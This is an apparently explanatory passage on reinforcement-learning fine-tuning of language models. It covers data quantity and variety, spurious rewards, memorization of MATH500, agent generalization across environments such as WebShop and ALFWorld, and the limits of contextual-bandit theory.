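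The test score kept rising long after the training question had become easy. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the language model began to mix its solution with gibberish in several languages, but it still answered the test questions normally.

Much of this gain doesn't come from learning mathematics. Before training, the language model sometimes repeated a word endlessly and never gave an answer. Training it only to produce more varied text, with no reward for correct answers, raised its score to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues think that correcting the format explains much of the gain for some examples and for the full set. MATH500 is also a questionable test for Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that Qwen models had memorized some of its problems, and that training with incorrect rewards helped the models recall them. It found no such effect for Llama or OLMo.

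Rahman and colleagues varied the number of training prompts from 8 to 2,048. They chose prompts that the language model could solve sometimes but not always, and picked the training sets at random within each level of difficulty. For Qwen, the number of prompts made almost no difference in maths and science, but it did matter for questions about graphs, which are probably rare in Qwen's pre-training data. Llama needed at least 512 prompts for meaningful gains.

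With eight maths prompts, Llama's training reward levelled off after 55 steps, while the maths-trained Qwen's took 302. But Llama's test score on MATH500 rose by only 10.8 points, compared with 29.7 for Qwen. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests memorization. A Llama model generalized much better after further pre-training on maths and training on worked solutions, so the difference seems to come from what a model has learned before fine-tuning.

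Models can also overfit large training sets. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH training set for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training questions rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its score on new questions stayed at about 72%. By the end, nearly solved questions made up 64% of the training signal, up from 16%.

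Repeating prompts is not necessarily harmful. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) kept the total amount of training constant and repeated smaller sets of prompts more times. Performance depended mainly on the total amount of training, as long as the repetition was moderate. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) offers a reasonable way to reconcile these results. A small set is enough if the language model already has the skill and the prompts are neither too easy nor too hard for it. A large set is needed for rarer skills or to cover several subjects.

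### Does variety help more than quantity?

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming-contest problems with 20,000 artificial ones of four kinds. The artificial problems led to better results on maths tests, which neither set targeted. They also raised the chance of finding at least one correct solution to a new programming problem in ten attempts.

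*RLVE* tested whether more varied training problems would help a language model that had stopped improving on a set of about 136,000 problems. Training it on 400 kinds of generated problem raised its average score on six tests by 3.4 points. Continuing to train on the original set raised it by 0.5 points, using more than three times as much computation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because only the new problems adapted to the model's level.

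For language models that use tools, the relevant number may be how many environments they train in. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained three Qwen models in 50, 75 and 85 environments, and each model improved with more environments, with diminishing returns. In *Agent-World*, the average score across four tests rose by 20 points with about 2,000 environments, but half of that gain came from one web-search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

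### Agents in unfamiliar environments

The contextual MDP describes the problem well when a language model acts over many turns. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) draws a goal at the start of each episode and maximizes the expected reward over goals. This is the objective of a contextual MDP in which the agent sees the goal, though the paper doesn't use that name. The rest of the environment is usually only partly visible. In an example text game from *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, but it can't see the full map.

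Contexts can differ in the task or in the rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that practising more tasks under one set of rules cannot replace practice under different rules. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the distinction. Xi, Guo and colleagues trained each Qwen model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA requires a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game, ALFWorld involves household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table shows the change in score in points.

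| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 72.6 | 6.3 | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 18.1 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 59.4 | −0.7 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 78.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 24.7 | 1.4 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

Models generalized much better to new tasks in a familiar environment than to unfamiliar environments. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. But after training in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Training in a mixture of environments gave better results overall, though testing in one of those environments no longer measures transfer to an unfamiliar one.

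Formally, these environments don't share their states and actions. *AgentRL* (2025) gives each task its own state and action sets. One can make the environments fit the definition of a contextual MDP by treating all text as the common action set, much as a designer can add imaginary motors to a Kinetix scene. The language model must still find out which commands each environment accepts, because a command that works in one may be meaningless in another.

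### What the prompt leaves out

The prompt that the policy observes is rarely the whole context. *ReSyn* (2026) represents each training problem as a question paired with a program that checks answers, and gives the language model only the question. For a well-posed maths problem, leaving out the program hides nothing essential, because the question determines the answer. The omission matters when the reference answer is wrong. In the sail problem, the reference answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate and was the starting model's usual answer, so training rewarded the less accurate answer.

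A user's intent is a more serious case. Suppose 60% of the people who ask for a summary want a paragraph and 40% want a list. A language model that has to answer at once can satisfy at most 60% of them, however well it writes. If satisfying a user gives a reward of 1 and asking first subtracts 0.1, a model that asks can get 0.9. Only a description with several turns captures the value of asking, because a bandit episode ends after the first response.

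A learned reward adds an error that the generalization gap doesn't measure. Suppose a reward model gives a policy an average reward of 0.90 on training prompts and 0.88 on new ones, while people would rate it 0.70 on the new ones. The measured gap is 0.02, but the policy is 0.18 worse on new prompts than the reward model indicates. Testing the reward model separately may not show how useful it is for training. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025), policies trained on token-level rewards did better than policies trained on a whole-response reward model, even when the whole-response model was more accurate on test data.

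Standard theory also leaves out the most important fact about fine-tuning, that it starts from a pretrained model. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (Levy and Mansour, 2026) proves a regret bound of about $\sqrt{K|A|L}$, where $L$ is again the logarithm of the number of candidates in the function class. This is the best possible rate for a general contextual bandit, but it is useless when $|A|$ is $10^{470}$. The sampling bound for training contexts doesn't help either, because it exceeds 1 with eight prompts and $\log|\Pi| = 20$.

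Neither bound accounts for the probabilities that the language model assigns to responses before fine-tuning. A model that already solves a problem a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average to find a correct response, however many possible responses there are. Pre-training also connects the prompts, so an update on a question about wind can improve answers about geometry. A function class could express such connections, but nobody has described them precisely enough to predict which prompts will help with which others. Wang and colleagues found that even the subject of the training question was a poor guide. For instance, a number theory example helped less with number theory than a precalculus example did.
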